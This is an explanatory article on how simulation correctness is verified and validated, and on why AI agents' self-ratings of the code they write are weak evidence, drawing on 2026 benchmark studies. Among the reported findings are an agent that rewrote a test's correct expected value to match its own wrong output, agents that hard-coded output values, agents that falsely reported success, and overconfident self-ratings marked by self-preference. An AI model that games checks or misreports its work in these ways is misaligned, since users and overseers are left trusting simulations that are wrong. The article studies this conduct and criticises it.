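# Why an AI system's own ratings and "physics validation" claims can overstate the correctness of simulations it writes

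## What does it mean for a simulation to be correct?

A computer simulation is a program that calculates how a physical system behaves, such as how air flows over a wing, how heat spreads through a reactor core, or how fast a dropped ball is moving when it lands. Engineers use simulations when an experiment would be slow or expensive, and sometimes when no experiment is possible. *Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics* (Oberkampf and Trucano, 2002), a review from Sandia National Laboratories, gives the example of a nuclear plant's containment building failing at full scale. No one would run that test, so decisions about such a failure rely on simulations.

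AI systems now write a growing share of these programs. They often work as agents, meaning language models that can run code, read the results and revise their work over many steps. An agent often delivers its finished code with a verdict, such as a score of "9.5/10" or a statement that it has validated the physics. How far to trust that verdict depends on what "correct" means for a simulation. The word covers several properties, and a simulation can have some of them without the others.

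### The parts of a simulation

In a simulation of a ball that falls 100 metres from rest, the governing equations describe the physics. Here they come from Newton's second law, with gravity pulling the ball down and air resistance opposing its motion. Parameters are the fixed numbers in those equations, such as the strength of gravity and the ball's drag coefficient. Initial conditions describe the start, here a height of 100 m and a speed of zero. Boundary conditions describe what happens at the edges of the simulated region. A single falling ball has hardly any, but in a simulation of a hot metal plate they would specify whether each edge is insulated or stays at a fixed temperature.

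Most such equations can't be solved exactly, so a numerical method replaces them with arithmetic that the code carries out. The method might move the ball forward a hundredth of a second at a time, or divide the air around a wing into a grid of small cells. Oberkampf and Trucano call the mathematics, including its initial and boundary conditions, the conceptual model, and the program the computerized model.

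Any of these parts can be wrong while the program runs smoothly. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, show this with a diffusion problem, in which a substance spreads through a rectangle with a round hole in it. They solved the intended problem and then five variants, each with one change. One variant let the wall of the hole absorb the substance instead of blocking it. Another lacked the term for sources and sinks. A third used a single diffusion rate where the rate should have varied by location. A fourth started from the wrong initial distribution, and the fifth calculated a steady state although the problem was about change over time. All five ran to completion and produced plausible pictures.

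### Three questions

Engineers call checking whether code solves its equations verification, and they divide it into two kinds. *Code verification* checks that a program solves its equations correctly, typically by running it on a problem with a known answer. *Solution verification* estimates the numerical error of one particular run, for which nobody has the exact answer.

Changing the time step is one way to make such an estimate. Suppose a program moves the ball during each step at the speed it had when the step began. Ignoring the air, this method gives a landing speed of 44.8 m/s with steps of 0.1 seconds and 44.5 m/s with steps of 0.05 seconds. The exact answer is 44.3 m/s. Halving the step roughly halved the error, so an analyst without the exact answer could have estimated the error from the trend. ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), teaching material on verification, validation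 and uncertainty quantification from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, describes repeated runs with finer grids or different time steps as a common technique. In Oberkampf and Trucano's scheme, solution verification covers errors from coarse grids, long time steps, iterations that stop too early and computer rounding, while code verification covers programming mistakes.

None of this involves the real world. A program can solve a set of equations perfectly when the equations describe nothing that exists.

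*Validation* checks whether a simulation's equations describe the world by comparing the simulation with measurements of the real system, for a stated use. ASME gives the example of a traffic model intended for rush hour, which data from a quiet Sunday morning will not validate. Measurements contain errors too, so validation yields a degree of agreement, and only for the cases someone has compared. Oberkampf and Trucano write that models of physics "cannot be proven correct, they can only be disproved."

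For decades, the correctness of simulations was discussed under two headings, verification and validation. These leave a gap that matters a great deal once an agent writes the code. The standard definition of verification compares the program with the *developer's* description of the model. If one person both conceives the model and programs it, that description is also the request. If a user makes the request and an agent develops the program, the description may be the agent's own, and the program can match it exactly without being what the user wanted.

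A further question is whether the simulation has *specification fidelity*, meaning that the equations, conditions and values in the code are the ones the user requested. Song and colleagues call this "intent fidelity" and observe that ordinary verification and validation take it for granted, because both assume that the input file states the equations its author intended.

The word "validation" can mislead because its meaning varies between fields. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, whose definitions dominate in software, uses it for testing whether a program complies with its specified requirements, which is much closer to specification fidelity than to comparison with nature. In 2002, Oberkampf and Trucano expected this to cause long-term confusion, and ASME still warns students that systems engineers mean something different by the same words. A programmer may therefore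 use "validated" properly without ever having looked at a measurement.

### A ball that falls too fast

Suppose a user asks for the speed of a ball after a 100 m fall, with air drag that grows as the square of the speed. The agent's code leaves the drag out. The landing speed is then

v = √(2gh) = √(2 × 9.81 × 100) = 44.3 m/s.

The code prints this number along with an energy check. The potential energy the ball has lost equals the kinetic energy it has gained, to within rounding error, so the simulation appears correct.

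With drag, the ball accelerates less and less as it approaches its terminal speed vₜ, at which the drag balances its weight. The equation of motion becomes

dv/dt = g(1 − v²/vₜ²).

Goshen College's *Quadratic resistance* solves this for speed and for distance as functions of time. Eliminating the time between the two solutions gives the speed after a fall of y metres:

v = vₜ √(1 − exp(−2gy/vₜ²)).

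With drag, a ball with an assumed terminal speed of 43 m/s reaches about 34.8 m/s after falling 100 m. The drag-free code gives a speed that is 27% too high and a kinetic energy that is 62% too high. Nave's *Freefall Velocity vs Distance for Quadratic Drag* gives vₜ²/2g as the characteristic distance over which a falling object approaches its terminal speed. The error is this large because the ball falls farther than its characteristic distance of 94 m.

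The code would pass verification, because 44.3 m/s is the exact answer to the drag-free equation, and smaller time steps or a better numerical method would give the same result. It fails on specification fidelity because the user asked for drag. Nobody has attempted validation, which would require comparing the result with measurements of a real dropped ball.

Adding the drag would fix the code's fidelity but leave validation open, because the 43 m/s is an assumption. For a baseball, McGraw Hill's physics textbook lists a terminal speed of 40 m/s, Goshen College suggests about 80 miles per hour (36 m/s), and Nave's *Terminal Velocity* lists 33 m/s, assuming a drag coefficient of 0.5. The formula then gives landing speeds of 33.6, 31.7 and 30.2 m/s, respectively. Checking the code cannot show which is right for a particular ball.

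Comparing a simulation with a measurement can also mislead if it is the only check. If the drag-free code had also used a wrong drop height of 61.6 m, it would have printed 34.8 m/s, the same speed as a real ball with a terminal speed of 43 m/s dropped from the correct height. Oberkampf and Trucano warn that errors can cancel in this way and make a solution appear validated, which is one reason they put verification first.

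### How much a passed check is worth

An energy check can reassure a reader, but here it passes for both the correct simulation and the faulty one. A sensible check tests whether the sum of kinetic energy, potential energy and work done against drag stays constant. In the correct simulation, the ball loses about 38% of its initial potential energy to the air, and the sum stays constant because the check counts that loss as work done against drag. The faulty code does no work against drag, so its kinetic and potential energy alone add up to a constant.

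Medicine has a standard measure for this. Deeks and Altman (2004), in *Diagnostic tests 4*, define the likelihood ratio of a test result as the probability of that result in people who have the disease, divided by its probability in people who do not. For a check on a simulation, the equivalent is

likelihood ratio = (probability of a pass if the simulation is right) / (probability of a pass if it is wrong).

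The odds after a check equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. In Deeks and Altman's example, 28.4% of patients with obstructive airway disease had smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for 40 years or more, compared with 1.4% of patients without the disease. The likelihood ratio is about 20, so this smoking history raises a 10% probability of disease to 69%. Deeks and Altman treat ratios above 10 as strong evidence in most circumstances.

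At a ratio of 1, the result changes nothing. *Rule of 100* (Westover, Shapiro and colleagues, 2018) proves this in three lines and calls such tests "informationless". They are also easy to overlook. The same team reviewed 219 medical abstracts that reported a test performing at or near chance, and 41 of them presented the test as useful.

Three possible checks on the falling ball cover the whole range:

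| Check | Code with drag | Code without drag | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kinetic plus potential energy stays constant | fails | passes | 0 |
| Energy stays constant once the work against drag is included | passes | passes | 1 |
| Speed never exceeds the terminal speed of 43 m/s | passes | fails | no upper limit |

The check in the top row is worse than useless because it rejects the correct code. The check in the bottom row catches the fault because a ball dropped from rest can't exceed its terminal speed, and 44.3 m/s is more than 43 m/s. But it succeeds partly by luck, since from 90 m the same faulty code would have printed 42.0 m/s and passed.

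A likelihood ratio depends on which wrong simulations one considers. The energy check is very good at detecting a numerical method that creates energy. It would reject the crude stepping method described earlier, which at steps of 0.1 seconds lands the ball with about 2% too much energy for the drag-free equation it is solving. The same check accepts the code whose speed is off by 27%, so passing it is evidence about the arithmetic but, in this case, not about the missing force.

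Likelihood ratios close to 1 also occur in practice. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave ten coding agents 73 ordinary software tasks, none involving physics, divided into 263 stages. It compared the agents' own final tests with hidden tests of the behaviour each stage had requested. Agents finished 73.8% of stages with their own tests passing. Of those stages, 52.7% also passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages. These figures imply that the agents' own tests passed in about 77% of the stages that passed the hidden tests and about 70% of the stages that failed them. The likelihood ratio is therefore roughly 1.1, so a pass on the agent's own tests was almost no evidence that a stage was correct.

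### Self-ratings, sign-off statements and references

A *self-rating* is a score or probability of success that a model gives to work that it, or a copy of it, produced, such as the "9.5/10" or "I am 90% confident that this is correct". A *sign-off statement* is a statement by whoever wrote the code that it has been checked, such as "physics validated". Both have likelihood ratios, just as tests do. If a model gives 9.5 to nearly everything it writes, right or wrong, the score is as little use as the energy check was to the user who wanted drag. Researchers have to measure how far real scores differ between right and wrong work, because the difference can't be determined from the wording of the score.

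A *reference* is a trusted answer from outside the code under test, such as an exact solution, an established program or a measurement. For the ball, the formula that gives 34.8 m/s can be a reference for checking whether a program solves the drag equation, and a radar reading of a real ball can be one for checking whether that equation and its terminal speed describe the ball. The energy check had no reference because it compared two outputs of the same code.

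"Outside" is the most important word in that definition. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examines agents that write finite element code, the standard kind of program for calculating stresses in solids. In one task, on how a metal hardens as it deforms, an agent built on the model Kimi K3 had a test that contained the correct expected stress. When its own code produced a different value, the agent replaced the expected stress with a calculation that matched the incorrect output.

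## How often does AI-written simulation code run but solve the wrong problem?

A self-rating of 9.5/10 deserves more trust when the model's code is usually right than when it is wrong half the time, because the odds that code is correct after a check depend on the odds before it. In 2026, several research groups measured how often AI-written simulation code is correct. The most useful figure here is the share of wrong simulations among those that run, since a crash makes the failure obvious.

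### Input files that run and differ from the request

The most detailed measurement comes from Song and colleagues, whose diffusion examples appeared above. They built MooseBench, a set of 220 simulation requests for MOOSE, a widely used open-source program for problems such as heat flow and mechanical stress. A MOOSE user writes an input file that lists the terms of the equations, their coefficients and the boundary conditions (the conditions at the edges), and MOOSE solves the equations. Nearly half of the requests concern heat conduction, and the others cover elastic and permanent deformation, flow through porous material and changes of phase. An easy request describes a thin membrane with a concentration of 1 on one side and 0 on the other. The largest describes a chain reaction between three substances in a tube and needs ten terms and six boundary conditions.

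Experts wrote a reference file for every request, and a program compared each AI-written file with it item by item. An item counted as a violation if it definitely differed from the reference, whether through a missing or extra term, a wrong coefficient, a boundary condition of the wrong type or value, a wrong starting state, or a steady calculation instead of one that changes over time. Numbers had to agree to one part in a million. The program recorded an item as unresolved if it couldn't tell whether it differed.

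| Model | Runnable files with a violation | Requests that led to a runnable file | Requests that led to a runnable file satisfying every check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 30% | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 66% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59% | 51% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 60% | 41% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 66% | 50% | 13% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 68% | 65% | 17% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash each wrote the file in one attempt from the request alone. Between 41% and 60% of their runnable files contained a violation, and only 14–27% of all requests led to a file that ran and satisfied every check. These figures count a file as having run if MOOSE started solving, even if it later failed. Among files that ran to completion, the share with violations was similar, at 39–56%.

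The GPT-6 models first wrote down the equations and conditions they would use, but this did not obviously help. GPT-6 Sol had the highest rate in the table and GPT-6.1 Terra the lowest, so the choice of model matters a lot, and a newer model does not guarantee a better result. Song and colleagues ran the GPT models with reasoning switched off, so the models did not work through the problem at length before answering. This probably makes all the GPT figures too pessimistic.

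Most of the mistakes were in the physics. Of the 180 runnable files with violations from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, 104 had a wrong coefficient and 83 had a wrong boundary condition. In only seven were the errors limited to the size of the region or the time span. Song and colleagues had told these models to copy every stated value exactly and never replace one with 1.0 or another default. In a later experiment, GPT-5.4 wrote a file with a heat diffusion coefficient of 1.0, although the model's own summary of the request gave 30.

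MOOSE runs such files because it adds up whatever terms they contain, and an equation without its source term still has a solution. Omitted boundary conditions are even easier to miss, because by default MOOSE lets nothing flow through an edge with no condition. The absorbing hole described earlier is the opposite mistake, because the user wanted the default there and a single added condition overrode it.

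A difference in the input file doesn't always change the answer, so Song and colleagues also compared solutions. They chose 98 requests before any model had written a file, ran the files from the three single-attempt models, and got 120 results that they could compare with the reference solution. Of the 63 results from files with a violation, 56 were off by more than 1%, compared with six of the 48 from files that satisfied every check. The median error for files with a violation was 1.93, on a scale where a result of zero everywhere scores 1 and a correct result with its sign reversed scores 2. For the compliant files, the median error was about 0.004%.

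One exception, a file with a violation, described a stretched bar through an equivalent diffusion equation, so its answer was right and the violation was a false alarm. Two of the compliant files were also exceptions. Their answers were off by about 100% because they, like the expert references, used a mesh too coarse to capture a layer 0.3 mm thick. The reference solution was therefore unreliable too, and matching the reference file did not ensure a correct answer.

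The experts had also given 38 reaction terms the wrong sign, across 34 of the 220 reference files. Song and colleagues found and corrected these errors before the final count.

### Molecular dynamics: easy and hard tasks

LAMMPS is a standard program for simulating the motion of individual atoms. Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages*, had eight models write ten LAMMPS scripts for each of three tasks. They ran every script for ten time steps, enough to reveal most crashes, and then compared its settings with a list of physical criteria. These included the spacing of the atoms, the temperature, the heating rate and the size of the time step. Their counts give the following rates of failure among scripts that ran as written:

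| Task | Ran as written, of 80 | Fully correct | Wrong, as a share of those that ran |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hold an aluminium crystal at room temperature and pressure | 61 | 58 | 5% |
| Heat a nickel crystal from 300 to 2,500 K | 26 | 23 | 12% |
| Fire a niobium projectile at a niobium target at 2 km/s | 11 | 1 | 91% |

Aluminium crystal scripts that ran were almost always right, so a user could have treated a clean run as decent evidence of correctness, but a clean run of an impact script meant very little. The 91% is less certain than the other figures because nine of the eleven impact scripts that ran came from models released in 2026, for which Holbrook and colleagues had only an automated check of accuracy. Experts had examined the older models' scripts by hand.

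Many of the impact scripts set the projectile's speed to 2000, as if the units were metres per second. But these simulations measured speed in ångströms per picosecond, so 2000 means 200 km/s, a hundred times too fast. Other scripts set the crystal's lattice spacing to 1 Å, a generic value that suits no metal. Using that value is the same kind of mistake as using a coefficient of 1.0 in MOOSE.

Holbrook and colleagues also gave two agents a tool that checks a script's grammar and tries a ten-step run. The agents, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, attempted each task once, and five of the six scripts were fully correct. The trial is too small to show that the tool helped, especially since most of the first drafts already passed it with few errors. The sixth script, Sonnet 4.6's impact script, passed every automated stage but made the simulated system 3.3 times too large in each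 direction, or about 36 times too large in volume. Someone would have had to look at the atoms or the thermodynamic output to notice the error.

### Fluid dynamics: one benchmark, very different scores

The failure rate measured in fluid dynamics depends heavily on the scoring. *CFDLLMBench* (Somasekharan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on fluid dynamics questions and simulations. The best model answered 92% of 90 multiple-choice questions correctly, but the best success rate on 24 tasks that required a simulation in Python was 14%.

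The largest part of the test set, FoamBench, has 126 tasks for the open-source flow program OpenFOAM. The 110 basic tasks are variations on 11 official OpenFOAM tutorials, and specialists designed the other 16 from scratch. On the basic tasks, the best agent, built on Claude Sonnet 3.5, produced simulations that ran in 83.6% of cases and were accurate in 33.6%, so about 60% of the simulations that ran were wrong. The agent succeeded on 25% of the 16 harder tasks. One of those tasks specified the positions of two square obstacles in a stream, and the agent built the wrong geometry.

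Newer agents do far better on the basic tasks. Shi and Zhang (2026), in *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*, used Claude Opus 4.6 in an ordinary coding agent and reached a 96.4% success rate under the benchmark's own accuracy criterion. The agent had to read a relevant tutorial first and could call OpenFOAM's programs up to ten times. Without tutorials, the rate was 80.9%. These results come from single runs, but a gain from 34% to 96% is too large to be noise. The gain is strong evidence that a current agent can configure a familiar kind of simulation correctly when it has a worked example and chances to fix its errors.

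Two months later, Yin, Chen and colleagues (*EasyFoam*, 2026) applied stricter rules to all 126 tasks. They accepted a simulation only if it finished, was numerically sound and gave the requested physical quantities within set tolerances, and they counted missing evidence as a failure. Their agent, built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, finished 97.6% of the tasks but produced an acceptable simulation for 41.3%. Under the original scoring, Shi and Zhang had scored an agent based on DeepSeek V4 at 89%. The agents and OpenFOAM versions also differed, so the stricter rules explain only part of the drop.

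Some simulations that fail under such rules may be physically correct. In one task, the user prescribed 500 iterations for a simulation of flow through a square bend. The program exited normally after 145 because the agent had kept a tutorial's rule that stops the run once the solution has settled. The computed flow may well have been right by then, but part of the requested output was missing.

Yin and colleagues also wrote 100 harder tasks, including shock waves, rising bubbles, pumps and the air flow around a car. Their agent finished 72 of these and produced an acceptable simulation for six. Fifty-six simulations were numerically sound but failed on the physical quantities. This time the main problem was wrong values rather than missing output, as 51 of the 56 contained the required measurements but disagreed with the reference on at least one.

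### Reproducing published physics papers

*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 published physics papers from 11 fields and asked them to write the simulations from scratch and match the published numbers. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 92% for delivering everything required and 78% for understanding the method, but 43% for correct code and 21% for accurate data. Its overall score, weighted mostly towards the data, was 34%. No agent exceeded 90% on all four measures in any task.

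The wrong simulations often looked plausible. In a nuclear structure task, an agent replaced the full equations, in which the particles affect the forces that act on them, with a simpler equation and a fixed force field. Its binding energies and nuclear radii were reasonable, but the energies of individual particles were off by 6 to 14 MeV, against a tolerance of 0.5 MeV. In several other tasks, agents whose simulations failed filled the output files with hard-coded values or numbers from simple formulas. Qiu and colleagues published these results in March 2026, and OpenAI has since released stronger models.

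The best agent scored far higher for understanding the method than for carrying it out, so a lack of physics knowledge doesn't explain these results well. In a task on strong-field ionisation, an agent described the equations correctly but then inverted a condition in its code, which excluded the main routes to ionisation.

Mistakes like this often produce no error message. Qiu and colleagues found that agents almost never traced a strange result back to its cause.

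### Why the rates differ so much

A simulation has many settings, and one wrong setting can spoil the result, whereas a multiple-choice question about fluid dynamics needs only one right answer. If a model gets each item in an input file right 97% of the time, independently of the others, a file with four items will be entirely right 89% of the time. That is roughly the number of terms and conditions in the membrane request. A file with 17 items, roughly the number in the chain-reaction request, will be entirely right only 60% of the time. This calculation is only a rough guide to why larger simulations fail more often, because Holbrook and colleagues found that real errors tend to occur together.

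Many requests also leave out details. Nickel and aluminium simulations need a formula for the forces between atoms, and LAMMPS has several closely related commands for it. Holbrook and colleagues did not specify which one to use, because specialists normally know. Incorrect use of these commands was the most common failure they saw. The papers in PRBench often described only part of the numerical method, and the agents filled the gaps with the choices most common elsewhere. In one paper on the strong nuclear force, k stood for the tension of a "string" between quarks, but an agent took it for κ, a different parameter in modern software.

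A model can start solving the wrong problem before it writes any code, when it interprets the request. GPT-5.4 wrote down its interpretation of each of the 220 MooseBench requests, and about 160 of these differed from the expert reference in at least one entry. Some of the differences may reflect ambiguity in the requests, but a user who makes an ambiguous request still gets a simulation, which may not be the one they had in mind.

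The studies' scoring standards are harder to compare because they use different units. FoamBench accepts a simulation if its mean squared error is at most 10% of the mean square of the correct solution. Taking the square root, this allows a typical error of up to 32% of the solution's size. Song and colleagues' 1% threshold is about 30 times stricter on that scale.

Giving a model chances to repair its code also helps, but more with some errors than others. Shi and Zhang's agent solved 71.8% of the basic FoamBench tasks when limited to two calls to OpenFOAM's programs, and 96.4% when allowed ten. Part of that gain came from tasks that need more than two calls even without repairs. Song and colleagues gave models the log of their MOOSE run and one chance to revise the file. For the five OpenAI models, the average score for fidelity to the request, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by less than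 0.02. A log can expose a misspelt command, but it doesn't show that the model left out a boundary condition the user wanted.

An agent can still notice that a result makes no sense. *OSWorld-Science* (2026) includes 14 OpenFOAM tasks, on which agents earned 47.3% of the available credit on average. Successful runs differed from failures in whether the agent saw an implausible value and concluded that it had set the problem up incorrectly, not in how many checks it made.

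So there is no single base rate. A reader has to choose the one closest to the case at hand, and the choice matters a lot. Excluding unresolved files, 28% of GPT-6 Sol's runnable MOOSE files and 65% of GPT-6.1 Terra's satisfied every check. A favourable self-rating with a likelihood ratio of 10 would raise those figures to 79% and 95%. With a ratio of 1.1, like that of the software agents' own tests described earlier, it would raise them only to 30% and 67%.

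## How much does a model's rating of its own work tell you?

Researchers can measure the likelihood ratio of a real self-rating only on work whose correctness they can establish independently. Some of the clearest data come from ordinary software, and in those data the ratio is much closer to 1.1 than to 10.

### How a model produces a rating

A self-rating is text that a model writes in response to a prompt. The prompt usually contains the original request, the finished work and scoring instructions, sometimes with a list of criteria called a rubric. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tried several versions of this prompt in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. One version gave the judging model all the criteria at once and asked for the fraction that the work met, such as "2/3". Another gave it one criterion at a time and asked only for true or false.

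This procedure doesn't require the model to measure anything. An agent may run the code or compare its output with a reference before answering, but it can also just read the work and write down a number. When the same model writes and rates the work, it also uses the same knowledge for both. A model that treated a coefficient of 1.0 as reasonable when it wrote an input file may well do so again when it rates the file.

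### Three separate faults

Suppose that 35 of 100 programs are correct. A model that gives every program a 35% chance of being correct has perfect *calibration*, because its stated probability matches the success rate. But it has no *discrimination*, the ability to rate correct work above incorrect work, so its ratings can't help anyone choose between the programs. A second model gives 95% to every correct program and 85% to every incorrect one. It is badly overconfident, but its discrimination is perfect, so a user who knew the pattern could pick out all 35 correct programs.

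A common measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right program gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random ratings have an expected AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ratings have an AUROC of 1. Likelihood ratios depend on discrimination, so although a user can correct for overconfidence, doing so can't add information missing from the ratings.

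*Self-preference* is a model judge's tendency to overrate its own outputs, beyond its general leniency. A judge that adds two points to its own work shows self-preference only if it adds fewer points to other work.

### Predicted and actual success on 100 software tasks

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues measured the first two faults directly and ran a small test of the third. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of programming problems that require changes to about four files on average, and had three models attempt them. For each attempt, another agent built on the same model received the task description and the finished patch (the set of changes to the code), explored the modified program, and estimated the probability that the patch was correct. This agent had read-only access, so it could not see test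 results.

The table gives the average estimates from this ordinary review and from a second version that told the reviewer to look for bugs first.

| Model | Actual success | Predicted, ordinary review | AUROC | Predicted, bug-seeking review | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 61% | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 62% | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 47% | 0.64 |

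In the ordinary review, the models overestimated their success by 34 to 55 percentage points, and their ratings barely separated good patches from bad ones. The AUROC figures are imprecise because there were only 100 tasks. The 95% interval for GPT-5.2-Codex runs from 0.46 to 0.70, so its ratings may separate good patches from bad ones modestly or not at all, but they are very unlikely to do it well.

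Trusting only Gemini 3 Pro's highest ratings would not have helped much. Most of its estimates were close to 100%, but only about 20% of those patches worked.

Seeing the finished patch may even have made the predictions worse. Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates before any model had written code, and all three AUROC figures were slightly higher, at 0.53 to 0.64. The differences are small enough to be chance, but one case suggests how a finished patch could mislead a reviewer. The task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the attempt, the model estimated a 45% chance of success and identified the main risk as uncertainty about the underlying browser engine's exact name for the setting. After reading a tidy patch, the reviewer raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

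Low confidence wasn't informative either. Kaddour and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 partway through its attempts to estimate its chance of success. Its average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its actual success rate of 27%. Its estimates fell slightly further in attempts that succeeded than in those that failed.

These were software tasks done by 2025 models, so the exact figures don't apply to an agent that writes physics code today, but one likely cause of the overconfidence still does. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026), agents carried out tasks such as filling orders and scheduling holidays in a company's business software. They almost always reported success, whether or not they had succeeded. One task required buying only from American suppliers. The database listed each supplier's country,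 but the agent's code looked for words such as "American" or "Northern" in the company name.

Ivanov and colleagues attribute the false reports to feedback that reveals only some errors. A misspelt field name produces an error message, but an order from the wrong country doesn't, so the agent assumes it has succeeded when its code runs. Simulation code gives the same kind of feedback. For example, MOOSE rejects a misspelt command but will run an input that is missing a source term.

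### What an approval is worth

An agent's approval can tell you little about whether a program is right. Suppose again that 35 of 100 programs are right, and that the agent approves 80% of the right ones and 72% of the wrong ones. The 80% is an assumption. The 72% is based on Kaddour and colleagues' ordinary review, in which reviewers gave 72% of the failed patches at least a 70% chance of success.

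The agent approves 28 of the 35 right programs and about 47 of the 65 wrong ones. Of the 75 approved programs, then, 28 are right:

28 / (28 + 47) ≈ 37%.

An approval raises a program's chance of being right from 35% to 37%. The likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.72, or about 1.1, similar to that of the software agents' own tests in *FeatureArc*. The AUROC of these verdicts is 0.54, in the middle of the range in the table. A rejection is slightly more informative, as seven of the 25 rejected programs (28%) are right.

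The agent approves 72% of its wrong programs, but a user can't see this without independently finding out which programs are wrong. To the user, the agent may look like a reasonable reviewer, because it rejects a quarter of its work and approves most of the correct programs. If it approved only 8% of the wrong programs, the likelihood ratio would be 10 and an approved program would have an 84% chance of being right.

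### Asking for bugs instead of a verdict

Kaddour and colleagues tried to make the ratings more useful with the bug-seeking review. They prompted the reviewer to find problems, such as edge cases and gaps, before estimating the chance of success. This lowered the average estimates by 12 to 15 points. It also cut the share of failed patches given at least a 70% chance of success, from 72% to 45%.

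A model may lower its estimates because it has detected bugs or because it has become more pessimistic overall. To separate the two, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the estimates fell for working and failed patches. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by 11 points for working patches and 12 for failed ones, so the bug-seeking prompt had made the model more pessimistic but no better at telling them apart. A standard statistical correction, fitted to the known outcomes, improved calibration far more, reducing the average gap between stated and actual success rates to 1 point, compared with 30 points for the prompt. But no such correction can improve the AUROC, because it doesn't change the order of the estimates.

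The prompt probably did help the other two models find bugs. Claude Opus 4.5's estimates fell by 16 points for failed patches and 8 for working ones, and Gemini 3 Pro's by 18 and 5. Neither difference is statistically significant on its own. One of the failed patches was supposed to make an online library's search return an extra identifier. The ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it 85%. The bug-seeking reviewer found that a later function would drop the identifier from the output, and gave it 25%.

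The bug-seeking review cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23, which is cheap for catching a mistake, but it still misses many. The ordinary reviewer gave another failed patch 92%, and the bug-seeking one, which found only "minor concerns", gave it 85%. Claude's AUROC of 0.64 is the best in the table. A judge that approved 64% of right programs and 36% of wrong ones would have the same AUROC, and its approval would raise a program's chance of being right from 27% to about 40%.

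### Does a model favour its own work?

Self-preference doesn't explain this overconfidence, because the models overrated each other's work too. Kaddour and colleagues tested this on a smaller sample by having two of the models review each other's patches. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches an average of 74% and Gemini 3 Pro's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. All four averages were too high. Both models rated GPT's patches higher, and part of that difference may have been deserved, since GPT's patches had also succeeded more often over the full 100 tasks.

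It may still exist as a smaller, separate fault. Measuring it is hard because a model might prefer its own answers for the good reason that they are better. Pombal and colleagues dealt with this by using criteria that a program can check, and by looking only at criteria that the work had failed. A judge that passes such a criterion is simply wrong. They then calculated

self-preference ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge passes) / (average share of unrelated models' failures that the judge passes).

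A judge that wrongly passes 30% of its own failures and 20% of failures by models outside its family has a ratio of 1.5.

Twelve models judged their own and each other's solutions to 177 programming problems, with each of 5,685 tests serving as a criterion. Eight of the twelve were clearly more likely to wrongly pass their own failures than those of unrelated models. The ratio between the two rates was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5, although GPT-5 was the most accurate judge overall, with 97% of its verdicts correct. A judge can't wrongly pass more than 100% of its own failures, so a ratio of 20 means that GPT-5 passed at most 5% of the unrelated models' failures. On simpler criteria, such as whether a text avoids commas, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but most were close to it and only two were statistically significant.

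A strong model's mistakes could be harder to spot, which would inflate its ratio. To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the solutions by how often all twelve judges got them right. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and zero in the easiest, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole effect. A model may still misread a problem the same way when it writes the code and when it judges it. This would give it a high ratio without any favouritism, and hiding the author's name would not help.

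By contrast, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, used a test that involved none of the models' own writing and found almost no average self-preference after adjustment. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences, 30 times over, then scored all the selections from 1 to 7 without knowing who had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. The largest gap was Kimi K2.6's, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge, and left out two judges whose scores barely varied (at least 81% fell on two neighbouring values for every criterion). The average self-preference was then 0.003 points.

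In a second experiment, the researchers told the judge that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", and half of the time the label was false. The label alone raised scores by an average of 0.43 points, while the true author made no detectable difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Six of them scored selections higher than in the blind test when the work was labeled as their own, and lower when it was labeled as another model's. When the ten models judged written research proposals, the "own" label again raised the overall score, by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, but slightly lowered the feasibility score.

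A later experiment with newer models had the opposite result on both counts. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight anonymous answers to each question. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models did. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the difference was 2.94 positions. When Ansari and colleagues revealed which model had written each answer, the effect weakened slightly, by 0.09 positions.

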